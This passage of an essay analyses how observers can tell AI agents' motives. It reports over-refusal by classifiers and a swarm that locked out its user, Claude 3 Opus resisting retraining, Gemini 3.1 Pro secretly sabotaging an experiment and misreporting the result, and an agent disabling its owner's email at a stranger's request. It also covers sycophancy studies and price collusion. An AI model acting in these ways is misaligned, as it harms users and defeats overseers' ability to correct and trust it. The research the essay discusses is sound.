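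In one game, Opus 4 began as a loyal ally of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then o3 persuaded it to change sides by promising a four-way draw, although the game could have only one winner. Soon after, o3 betrayed and eliminated Opus 4. Opus 4 seems not to have understood that the draw was impossible. If so, it did not choose peace over winning, though an onlooker could take it for a peace-loving player who hoped everyone might share the victory.

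This mistake does not show that Opus 4's honesty was also a failure of skill, because a model that is easy to fool may still be able to fool others. To test this, the organisers could have stopped the game at a point where a lie would help and asked a copy of the model to write the most useful false message it could. If the copy wrote a convincing message and saw what it would gain, Opus 4 was capable of lying and had held back. If the message was unconvincing, the organisers would learn little about the model's scruples.

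By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was lying to suppliers and misleading its competitors in Vending-Bench, so nobody should have relied on Opus 4's record to predict how later Claude models would negotiate. This does not prove that the earlier restraint was naivety, because the model, the task and the training had all changed.

### A stranger's secret

Skill matters just as much when an agent does something drastic. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave AI agents email accounts, access to a chat server and control of their own computers. Twenty people then interacted with them for two weeks, sometimes trying to make them fail. One participant emailed a secret to an agent she didn't own and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email. When she kept pressing, it disabled its own mail setup, so it could no longer use email for its owner. The message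 remained on the mail provider's server.

A sympathetic reader might call this loyalty, since the agent gave up something useful to keep a confidence. The owner could see malice, because his agent had responded to a stranger's request by wrecking part of his system. It could also have been a mistake by an agent that did not know where its email was stored.

The surviving message is strong evidence that the agent made an error, at least about the method. It did serious damage through an action that could not delete the email, so it cannot have understood what it was doing. This also makes malice less likely, because the damage to the owner makes sense as a misjudged attempt at deletion, and there is no sign that the agent wanted to harm him. But the error does not show why the agent was trying to protect the secret. It may have cared about keeping a confidence, or it may have been unable to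 keep refusing someone who would not stop asking.

The agent had better options. It could have told the participant that it was unable to delete the message, or asked its owner for help. An agent that never thought of these options lacked judgment, while one that considered and rejected them put a stranger's request ahead of its owner's interests.

The researchers could separate some of these explanations by repeating the request with a working delete button. An agent that had only lacked the right tool would delete the one message and leave the mail running, whether it was protecting a confidence or giving in to pressure. An agent that wanted to harm its owner would have reason to disable the mail anyway. The researchers could also withhold the button and tell the agent beforehand that the message would survive on the server. If the agent then left its mail alone and admitted it could not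 delete the message, the original damage was probably a mistake.

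## Checking whether the agent was pleasing whoever was present

The agent that disabled its own email for a stranger may have cared about keeping her secret, or it may have been unable to disappoint her. We can't tell which from her request, because deleting the message would have both pleased and protected her. An observer learns more from cases where pleasing someone and helping them require different actions.

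Suppose the customer who has had a terrible week asks for a free bar of chocolate. She mentioned a nut allergy earlier in the conversation, and the only bar left contains hazelnuts. The agent can be warm whether or not it gives her the bar, because warmth is a way of speaking. If it cares about her, meaning that it tends to act in people's interests, it will disappoint her by refusing and explain why, even if she insists. A sycophantic agent will hand over the bar once she insists, perhaps with a cheerful reminder to be careful.

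### How approval comes to reward flattery

When developers train a model on people's ratings, a flattering answer earns the same reward as a helpful one that people rate just as highly. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for sycophancy in personal advice, found that the preference datasets used in this training implicitly reward sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) also attributes chatbots' agreeableness partly to training on human feedback.

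Ratings are usually only one of several rewards, so the result depends on how developers weight them. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.88 to 0.74. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70, even though nobody asked for flattery. Something like this may have happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

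Researchers still disagree about how much people's preferences are to blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) challenges the usual account by measuring sycophancy at successive stages of three training pipelines. The starting level is hard to measure because many answers from models trained only to predict text were degenerate.

Training a model to sound warm can also make it sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used instructions for rewriting replies to express empathy, validate the user's feelings and use an inclusive "we", while preserving every factual detail. The models trained to be warmer still became less reliable and more sycophantic. A developer who wants only a friendlier tone may therefore get a model that is more willing to agree with its users' mistakes.

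### How sycophantic current models are

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that leading AI assistants, now obsolete, often deferred to users' mistaken claims. Researchers have since widened the definition of sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied flattery of the user's actions and self-image, which they call social sycophancy. A model can flatter users this way while disagreeing with what they say, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what is right for you".

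One study found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail. The models were tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the community had judged every poster to be at fault. The models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. They were also tested on a set of problematic actions. Most replies took no clear position, but 47% of those that did endorsed the action. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives forging a supervisor's signature as an example of these actions.

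The newest model in that comparison was GPT-5, so the figures describe systems from 2025 and earlier. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model received 60 opening messages in which a user described a decision and said which way he was leaning. On average across the messages, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy had neither risen nor fallen significantly since 2024.

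These rates don't show whether a particular agent was being sycophantic. The tests were about advice, and an agent that supports a user's opinions may still refuse them a refund. But if every model tested tends to favor the user, an observer should take sycophancy seriously as an explanation, even when the agent runs on a recent model.

### Flattery makes an AI seem more moral

Cheng and colleagues also tested how flattery affects its recipients. In one experiment, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post and read a reply in which an AI told them they were either in the right or in the wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified and morally acceptable or unjustified and morally unacceptable.

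| Difference between flattering and critical AI | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right participants felt (1–7 scale) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (1–7 scale) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Moral trust in the AI | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

Moral trust combined ratings of how moral, truthful, considerate and genuine the AI was, and of its integrity and goodwill. Participants therefore thought better of an AI's character when it took their side, even though its instructions made it do so no matter what they had done. They also described the flattering chatbot as objective and fair about as often as other participants described the critical one that way.

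The critical chatbot condemned everyone, so it was not a neutral comparison. Some of the difference in trust may come from annoyance at unfair criticism, and the experiments cannot show how a balanced adviser would have scored. The researchers also could not check who was at fault in the participants' own quarrels.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people and four language models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers concluded that people's preference for sycophantic AI and "blindness" to its sycophancy may make their attitudes more extreme and overconfident. Conlon and Schwardmann add that ordinary models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, while models made explicitly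 sycophantic or disagreeable sometimes did.

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment gives more reason to doubt that flattery fools people completely. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot before deciding. Although the chatbot favoured their leanings, people who had started on opposite sides ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the two sides would move further apart. With a second chatbot, told to be more sycophantic, the gap was about the same as without any chat.

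Participants found this second chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the flattering chatbot, but the alternative in that study was different. People may prefer a flattering chatbot to one that scolds them, and still prefer an ordinary, mildly agreeable chatbot to an obviously flattering one. If so, an observer is more likely to overlook mild sycophancy than the extreme kind.

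### The model that users wanted back

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement after it withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, called the model's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Formal tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good before launch, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. It has since added tests that do.

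In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, many of whom protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. They gave many reasons other than wanting to be flattered, and the model they were defending was not the April update. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user had relied on it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. Others objected mainly to losing the choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not represent users in general.

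OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, but removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that some users preferred its "conversational style and warmth" and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026), a report by supporters of the #keep4o campaign, found that among posts giving a reason for keeping the model, 36% cited a trusted relationship and 18% cited the failure of replacements. Some users also objected to being treated as unwell for valuing a relationship with an AI. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the movement accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would remain available.

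Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They sent GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini the same user messages in 14 emotional scenarios, and an AI judge scored the replies. Average empathy scores ranged only from 8.73 to 8.83 out of 10. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis. When a minor began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for crisis recognition, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-4o was better at avoiding risky advice.

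The difference users noticed may still be real, despite these scores. GPT-5-mini is the smallest model of its generation, and an AI judge may miss differences in rhythm or tone that a daily user would notice. But the results show that a model can seem like the only one that listens and still overlook that someone is in danger. A user's affection for a model is good evidence that it was pleasant to talk to, but much weaker evidence that it was looking after the user.

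### Nice to the boss, nasty to the staff

People can quickly recognize flattery when they see how the flatterer treats someone less useful. In *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998), participants found a person extremely dislikeable and "slimy" when he was likeable towards superiors and dislikeable towards subordinates. Later experiments in the same series suggested that being nice to a superior raises a suspicion of hidden motives, and being nasty to a subordinate confirms it. Participants noticed the pattern regardless of how much time they had to think. They also sometimes saw it where it did not exist, believing that a person had been nicer to superiors than he was.

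Suspicion also reduces the credit people give for a kind act. In *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (Vonk, 1999), 129 people rated 20 behaviours and gave likeable acts more moderate ratings when a superior benefited. In *Impressions of impression management*, Ham and Vonk (2011) use the example of John, who volunteers to help paint his boss's house. They argue that observers can infer that he is ingratiating as spontaneously as they can infer that he is helpful.

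A boss who is being flattered is less likely to be suspicious than bystanders are. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) explains this difference by drawing on Roos Vonk's 2002 research into why flattery works on its target. Praise is pleasant and matches the good opinion most people have of themselves, so the person receiving it has little reason to question it. Bystanders are more cynical because they don't get that pleasure. In her encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Vonk adds that flatterers are often unaware of what they are doing, so both sides may just feel that they get on well.

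Bystanders can also be biased. Chan and Sengupta argue in *Observing flattery* that people who watch someone else receive a compliment spontaneously compare themselves with that person. A colleague who calls the shop agent a flatterer may be reacting partly to having had to pay for his chocolate.

Some of these predictions have support from studies of machines. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* describes earlier experiments in which people liked a computer more when it flattered them, although one found this only among experienced computer users. The higher moral trust in Cheng and colleagues' flattering chatbot fits this pattern. But their participants were always in the user's role, even when reading about an imagined conflict, so the results cannot show whether a bystander would have been more suspicious. The participants also never saw the chatbot treat a less important person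 badly.

People may be less suspicious of a flattering AI than of a flattering person, because many think an AI has nothing to gain. Researchers could test this by showing a transcript of an agent flattering a user to both that user and a stranger, and asking each how much goodwill the agent had. They could then tell both that the agent had been curt with a delivery driver, and see whether the ratings fell as sharply as they do for people. Meanwhile, an operator who wants a second opinion on whether an agent is kind should ask someone who did not benefit from its kindness.

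### Swap, reverse, remove, disappoint

Four checks can help separate care from sycophancy. Each changes who would be pleased while keeping the facts as similar as possible.

An observer can start by presenting the same conflict to the agent from each side. For example, one customer reserved the last box of chocolates and another took it. Each describes the quarrel to a fresh copy of the agent and asks who was right. If the agent agrees with both customers, it is siding with whoever is writing. Both accounts must contain the same facts, or the agent may have good reason to reach different verdicts. The ELEPHANT benchmark contains pairs of opposing accounts like these, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used 1,000 of them.

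Even an impartial agent will sometimes contradict itself. Suppose that in each quarrel exactly one customer is in the wrong, and the agent judges each account independently and correctly 90% of the time. It will tell both customers they are right in 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of quarrels. If the observed figure is 40%, honest mistakes are a poor explanation. The observer should also test the agent through the interface its users have, because the model may be more or less sycophantic when developers connect to it directly.

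The next check keeps the person the same and reverses her stated view. Conlon and Schwardmann did this for all 30 of their decisions, including one about how much money to give another person. An AI that argues for generosity when the user is leaning towards giving, and for keeping the money when she is leaning the other way, has shown no generosity of its own. Across all the decisions, they estimate from a regression that the ordinary chatbot raised a typical argument for the higher option in about 41% of conversations with people leaning that way and 27% with people leaning the other way. For the chatbot told to be more sycophantic, the figures were about 48% and 15%. The ordinary chatbot adapted to its users, but it still gave them a good many arguments against the option they were leaning towards.

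An observer can also test what the agent does when nobody is writing to it. Suppose the agent is checking its accounts and finds that a customer paid twice for her chocolate last month. She has not noticed, no conversation is open and the agent's instructions do not cover old payments. If the agent cares about customers, it should tell her or return the money. If it mainly pleases whoever is writing to it, it will probably leave the account as it is, because nobody is there to please. The observer should judge the agent by its actions, because a model trained to sound warm may write kind words even in a note that nobody will read. The agent may also suspect that someone is checking its logs, so good conduct in private is weaker evidence than it would be if the agent were certain it was alone.

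The most direct check is to use a case in which the user will dislike the kind act, as with the hazelnut bar. The Reddit posts work similarly, assuming that someone who has behaved badly is better off hearing it. An observer also needs matching cases in which the user has done nothing wrong or faces no danger, because otherwise an agent that is simply harsh will pass. Cheng and colleagues' critical chatbot, for example, would have told all users that they had behaved badly, whether or not they had.

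The table shows what four explanations of the free chocolate predict in these situations. The instruction about free items is to give one to every new customer.

| Check | Care for customers | Sycophancy | An instruction about free items | Lack of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer describes the same quarrel | Same verdict both times | Sides with whoever is writing | No prediction | Inconsistent verdicts, whoever is writing |
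| A customer says she does, or does not, deserve a refund | Same advice both times | Advice follows her view | No prediction | Advice varies for no clear reason |
| A customer has overpaid and does not know | Tells her or returns the money | Does nothing | No prediction | Fails to notice |
| A new customer with a nut allergy insists on a free hazelnut bar | Refuses and explains | Hands it over | Hands it over, if it follows the rule literally | May hand it over, having forgotten the allergy |

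We can draw only one prediction from the instruction because it doesn't cover quarrels, refunds or old payments. An agent can also both follow an instruction and care about customers, in which case it would give out the free items and still refuse the hazelnut bar.

Three of the explanations could account for the dangerous gift in the last situation. Just before the agent decides, the observer can ask a copy of it whether the customer has any allergies. If the copy remembers the nut allergy and the agent hands over the bar anyway, forgetfulness is no longer a good explanation.

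An agent may also pass some checks and fail others. It might give both sides of a quarrel the same verdict but still be unable to refuse a customer who asks for a discount ten times, as the agent in Anthropic's shop often was. The observer should then say that the agent gives in to persistence, rather than call it sycophantic in general.

### When pleasing people is good service

A shopkeeper is supposed to please his customers, so it may seem unreasonable to fault an agent for pleasing people. Vonk points out that ingratiation makes social life easier, as when people keep quiet about a colleague's bad haircut. Someone who asks for help with a wedding speech may want encouragement, and many companies would be happy with an agent that readily agrees to small requests. OpenAI has said that users complain about preachy and overly cautious replies, and an agent that constantly corrects people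 serves them badly.

The definition of sycophancy covers only pleasing that sacrifices accuracy, duty or other people's interests. If a hotel's agent gives a guest a vacant room with a view, nobody loses out. Good advice also takes a person's preferences into account. A nervous investor and a bold one should get different suggestions, so some of the slant that Conlon and Schwardmann measured may be appropriate. Their ordinary chatbot also improved people's accuracy on questions with a right answer by 0.12 standard deviations.

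When pleasing one person harms someone outside the conversation, the harm is easy to miss. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that their flattering AI mentioned the other person in the conflict less often than the critical one did, and was less likely to consider that person's point of view. The user may have felt supported while a friend who deserved an apology never received one. So an observer has to check who else an agreeable reply affected before judging whether it was good service.

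An observer looking for sycophancy may also start to see it everywhere. Most requests are reasonable, so a caring agent will grant most of them. Suppose a caring agent grants 95% of ordinary requests and a sycophantic one grants 99%. Seeing an agent grant one gives the observer almost no evidence about which kind it is. But suppose the caring agent refuses 80% of requests that would harm the person making them, and the sycophantic one refuses 10%. The caring agent is then eight times as likely to refuse such a request. Seeing how an agent responds to one harmful request may therefore be more informative than seeing it grant many ordinary ones.

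## Judging refusals and disobedience

An agent that refuses a request usually displeases the person who made it, so sycophancy towards that person is a poor explanation for the refusal. Onlookers often go further and credit the agent with a conscience, partly because they expect software to obey, so a refusal seems revealing. They may also be thinking of human dissenters, such as an accountant who loses her job for refusing to sign false accounts. But an AI agent has no livelihood to lose, and refusing is ordinary behaviour for many models because developers train them to do it.

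### Four causes of a refusal

Suppose the owner of the shop tells the agent to take the nut warning off its hazelnut bars to sell more of them, and the agent refuses. The instruction is not legitimate, so the refusal is not a compliance failure, but we still don't know why the agent refused. It may have judged that a customer with an allergy could be badly hurt. It may have learned in training to refuse requests with wording similar to "remove the warning". A separate safety filter may have blocked the owner's message before it reached the agent. Or the agent may have had an aim of its own, such as keeping the product pages as it had written them.

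An observer can test whether an agent is weighing harm or reacting to words by changing the wording and the harm independently. A customer might order a dozen hot chocolate bombs, which are hollow chocolate balls that melt in warm milk. An agent that weighs harm will take the order, but one that reacts to the word "bomb" may not. The owner might ask the agent to "simplify the ingredients list" and attach a draft that leaves out the hazelnuts. That request sounds harmless but is as dangerous as the original request.

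Paul Röttger and colleagues built a test of this kind, called XSTest, in 2023. It contains 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). It also contains 200 harmful prompts, so a model cannot do well just by never refusing.

| Cause of the refusal | Harmless request, alarming wording | Harmful request, mild wording | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
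| Judgment about harm | Helps | Refuses | Tell the agent that the recipe no longer contains nuts, and see whether it removes the warning |
| Reaction to certain words | Refuses | Helps | Replace the words with neutral ones |
| Separate filter | Often blocks it | Often lets it through | Put a different model behind the filter |
| An aim of the agent's own | Depends on the aim | Depends on the aim | Change what the agent stands to lose, and keep the harm the same |

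These causes can occur together. An agent that is so sensitive to words that it refuses to sell chocolate bombs may still refuse to hide the hazelnuts, however politely the owner words the request. An observer who saw only the first refusal would miss that the agent also protects customers.

### How often models refuse by mistake

Filters can produce many refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers' attempts to measure Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of the current Fable 5.2. Evaluators reported that it refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks for AI agents. Anthropic had placed classifiers, separate programs that sort text into categories, in front of the model to screen every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. A flagged prompt never reached Fable 5, so the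 model cannot have weighed the harm in it, though an observer might take the refusals as a sign that it was unusually scrupulous.

The refusals seem to have depended more on a question's subject than on its danger. The testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the refused questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. The classifiers must have blocked at least 37% of the questions, because the difference comes from blocked questions that Opus 4.8 got right. On Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks, counting refusals as wrong lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

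These figures count all refusals, and some may have been justified because the task carried a real risk. But answering a science exam question rarely endangers anyone, so most of the refusals on GPQA Diamond were probably mistaken. A developer might accept these mistakes to block a few dangerous requests, but that product decision would not be evidence of the model's character.

Users could not always tell that a refusal had happened. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged prompts in place of Fable 5. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a log, not in the answer. So a user might have admired or resented Fable 5 for a reply that a different model wrote.

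### The swarm that locked out its user

In November 2026, a swarm of AI agents working together locked a user out of his own company's AI system. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) reports that the lockout lasted more than 24 hours and calls it a destructive refusal, in which an agent acts against the user as well as declining. A filter that blocks messages cannot lock anyone out, so the agents must have used their own tools and permissions.

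The user's cofounder blamed the safety training. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (2026), simeon_c notes that it is hard to talk current models into helping with something forbidden, such as a biological weapon. No human, simeon_c argues, could resist persistent, skilful attempts to do so without becoming paranoid about anything close to the subject. A model trained to resist them may likewise mistake a legitimate user for an attacker when his work comes near a forbidden topic. hadad points out that developers also train models to stand firm when a user objects or explains, because attackers object and explain too. If so, a locked-out user could have trouble regaining access, even with a good explanation.

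simeon_c presents this as a hypothesis and suggests experiments. In one, researchers would write a series of prompts that range from obviously unrelated to cybersecurity to closely related, and measure how often models act against the user at each step. simeon_c predicts a steep rise near cybersecurity. That result alone would not show that safety training was responsible, because requests about cybersecurity are also more likely to be harmful, and an agent with good judgment would object to more of them.

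Another proposed experiment would address this problem by comparing models with strong trained-in safeguards to models with weaker ones, combining each with filters of varying strictness. If agents acted against legitimate users only when the trained-in safeguards were strong, the training would be the likely cause. simeon_c also suspects, with less confidence, that filters alone could cause such behaviour, since a filter that blocks an agent may end its run.

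The company could also rerun the job twice in a sealed copy of its system, once unchanged and once with any alarming words replaced by neutral ones. If the agents locked the user out only in the unchanged version, they were probably reacting to the wording. If they did it both times, the wording would be a poor explanation, and the company should check whether the agents were acting on a judgment about harm or pursuing an aim of their own, such as finishing a job that the user was about to stop.

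simeon_c's best guess is that developers should remove most cybersecurity safeguards, and should keep the filters for biological risks but not the trained-in safeguards. simeon_c accepts that this would help unskilled attackers, but thinks it would help defenders too and that sophisticated attackers already get around the safeguards. One incident with an untested explanation is thin support for such a large change, though it is a good reason to run the experiments.

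### The case against destructive refusal

hadad has no objection to refusals as such. The agent should stop and tell the user that it cannot continue, and the company that provides the model can then ban the account or, in severe cases, notify the authorities. hadad's objection is to an agent that takes such decisions itself. Developers train refusals into models like any other behaviour, so a model that learns to sabotage users whom it disapproves of may not confine this to the cases its developers had in mind.

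If an agent locks out users who appear to be doing something terrible, an attacker could also exploit this just by planting a file that makes an innocent user look guilty. hadad imagines an agent doing routine maintenance on a hospital's medical records. A safeguard wrongly flags the work as a cyberattack, and the agent locks the records while doctors are performing critical procedures.

Even an accurate agent would mostly lock out innocent people, because few users are attackers. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 jobs are malicious, and the agent correctly flags 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate jobs. It will lock out 95 attackers and 999 innocent users, so about 91% of its lockouts will be mistakes. An agent that only declined suspicious jobs would make the same 999 mistakes, but each would harm the user much less. The real share of mistaken lockouts could be higher, since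 hadad notes that attackers can easily isolate an agent so that it has nothing important to lock.

A defender of the swarm could reply that a refusal leaves a wrongdoer free to carry on by other means, and that a company can undo a lockout more easily than a successful cyberattack. This argument would have some force if the agents had strong evidence that serious harm was imminent, and hadad allows that there may be exceptions in very extreme cases. But neither hadad nor simeon_c describes such an emergency. The argument defends the agents' motive better than their actions, since they may have been trying to protect someone and misjudged the user.

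### Resisting retraining and protecting other models

Observers have been more inclined to see integrity in Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic released in 2024. That December, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues reported an experiment in which they led the model to believe that Anthropic was retraining it to comply with every request, including harmful ones. In some runs, the model tried to stop the training from changing its values and stated this aim in its written reasoning. Some people admired it because those values included a concern about harm.

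Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues examined the motive in 2025 by running a similar experiment on 25 models. Only a few behaved similarly, and only Claude 3 Opus seemed to do so consistently to protect its goals. Part of its resistance did not seem to depend on the retraining's consequences, as if the model were averse to any change. Such an aversion differs from concern for the people a retrained model might hurt. A model with harmful values could have it too, and its developers would then struggle to correct the model. Researchers could learn more by testing whether a model resists retraining that would make it kinder, since a model that cared mainly about preventing harm would have little reason to resist.

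Some models also interfere on behalf of other models. In one simulation, Lynch and colleagues put an agent in charge of experiments at a fictional AI company. The next experiment would remove some of a model's capacity for introspection. Company records showed that the agent had already objected that the model would no longer be able to say it withdrew its consent, and that the project lead had overruled the agent.

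Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in another 8. In one of the secret cases, it reported a success and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions. It mentioned in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test. Nine other models intervened without permission in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs and told the team, except that Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid one intervention. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the figures do not measure how often models interfere in ordinary work.

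The records cast each agent as a colleague who had already objected, so a model may have interfered because it was continuing in that role rather than out of loyalty to a fellow model. Researchers could check by deleting the earlier objections and seeing whether the model still interferes. The results are also relevant to the November lockout. Many models overrode the people in charge even though the experiment had nothing to do with cybersecurity or biological weapons, so agents can turn against their users even when their work is not close to those topics.

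Claude Mythos Preview mislabeled transcripts far more often when correct labels would help train ethical refusals out of future models. This behavior is just as ambiguous, because the model may have been protecting other models or the practice of refusing unethical orders. To test which, researchers could repeat the task with transcripts in which a model had helped to commit fraud, and say that correct labels would help train future models not to do so. A model loyal to other models might mislabel those transcripts too, while one that cared about ethical conduct would label them correctly.

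### Whether a good agent would sometimes disobey

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution allows Claude to decline work it considers unethical, as a conscientious objector would, but asks it to be open about declining, even if it does not give its reasons. As Lynch and colleagues note, it also tells Claude to avoid "intentionally sabotaging or secretly withholding full effort" on assigned tasks. Claude is also told not to deceive the people it works for, and to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is watching. Gemini's secret interference would violate all of these instructions, although Google has published no comparable document for Gemini.

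When Claude's aims conflict, the constitution generally gives priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, even over Claude's other ethical commitments. The priority is there because training may, in Anthropic's view, have given a current model mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Anthropic accepts that Claude will therefore hold back even when acting against its overseers would have been right.

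On a rival view, an agent that always holds back in such cases is obedient but not good. Many examples from human history support this view. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although his instructions were to report an attack. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. People who hid refugees from the Nazis went further and lied to the police, and hardly anyone thinks less of them for it.

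Supporters of the constitution can agree that Petrov and those who hid refugees acted well, but they worry that nobody can yet reliably tell which AI models have judgment that good. Thousands of copies of a model may also be running at once and could all make the same mistake, whereas Petrov made a single decision. This argument will weaken if researchers find better ways to check a model's judgment, and Anthropic presents its priority on oversight as suited to the current stage of AI development.

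Lynch and colleagues' simulated fraud shows how difficult the middle cases are. In the run where GPT-5.5 warned the investors, it had first helped the founder send them a misleading notice, so it had a stronger reason than a bystander to put things right. But it had already told the lawyer handling the payments, which might have been enough, and it wrote to the investors while the founder was away.

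In another run, GPT-5.5 refused to send the notice because the figure in it was too low. In yet another, it sent the notice to 11 investors and removed the founder's payment to himself from a spreadsheet, but refused when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. Someone who saw only that last refusal would probably call the agent principled.

### What to ask about a refusal

Observers can begin to assess whether a refusal reflects good judgment by asking whether the agent was open about it. People cannot check the reasons of an agent that resists in secret, and a model with bad aims would have the same motive to hide. Secret disobedience can still be virtuous, as it was for people who hid refugees, but observers need much stronger evidence to conclude that an agent acting in secret was acting well.

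The observer should also ask whether the response was proportionate to the likely harm and to how sure the agent could be. The agent's stated reason may not be its real one, but the observer can at least check it against the facts in the records. If the danger the agent cited did not exist, the refusal may only have been a reaction to the wording of the request. If the agent did more than decline and harmed someone, that harm needs a separate justification.

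| Case | Was it open? | Was it in proportion? | Did the reason fit the facts? | Was there harm beyond declining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 refuses to send the misleading notice | Yes | Yes | Yes, the records contradicted the figure | No |
| GPT-5.5 warns investors after the founder tells it to stop | To the investors, but not to the founder | Arguable, since the lawyer already knew | Yes | It disclosed the founder's files |
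| Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interferes with an experiment | Not until someone asked | No, it could have declined to run it | Arguable, since the harm to the model is uncertain | It misled the team about the result |
| The swarm locks out its user | Apparently | No, unless there was an emergency | Not if simeon_c is right | The user lost access for over a day |

A refusal can pass all four checks by luck. Suppose the shop agent refuses to remove the nut warning because it refuses every request containing the word "warning". Its refusal will be open, proportionate and harmless, and the danger will be real. We would discover the luck only when the agent complied with the politely worded request to leave hazelnuts off the ingredients list, which doesn't contain that word.

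## What the agent's reasons and internal workings add

If the shop agent refuses to remove a nut warning because a customer could be hurt, it will probably also refuse to hide the hazelnuts in some other way. If it refuses because an inspector might notice, it may agree once the owner tells it that inspections have stopped. The refusals look the same, so an observer needs to know the agent's motive to predict whether it will refuse again. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it may reveal the motive.

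### What three models wrote about price-fixing

Andon Labs publishes some of this reasoning from its vending-machine simulations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to collude and wrote that "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". Andon Labs thought Opus 4.8 usually declined out of fear of the consequences. In one case, Opus 4.8 called raising prices with a competitor "risky and probably against the rules" and decided against it.

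On another occasion, Opus 4.8 considered whether it could be reported for colluding. It noted that agents had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, but it found no rule against coordinating prices and joined the agreement. An agent trying to avoid punishment would behave this way, colluding only when it thinks it is safe. Two excerpts are weak evidence, though, because the situations may have differed in other ways.

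Fable 5 gave itself excuses for misbehaving. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later pursued it, reasoning that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs suggests that models whose training rewarded misbehaviour still do not want to think of themselves as bad. Alternatively, the model may have wanted the money and written the kind of justification that people in its position write.

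If these reasons were the real ones, the models would behave differently from one another when nobody could find out. Sonnet 4.5 would still decline, Opus 4.8 would join the arrangement, and Fable 5 would join if it could describe the arrangement in acceptable terms. A company that lets an agent negotiate unsupervised should therefore prefer Sonnet 4.5's motive. Fear of being reported is still useful where the company checks the agent's emails.

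### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

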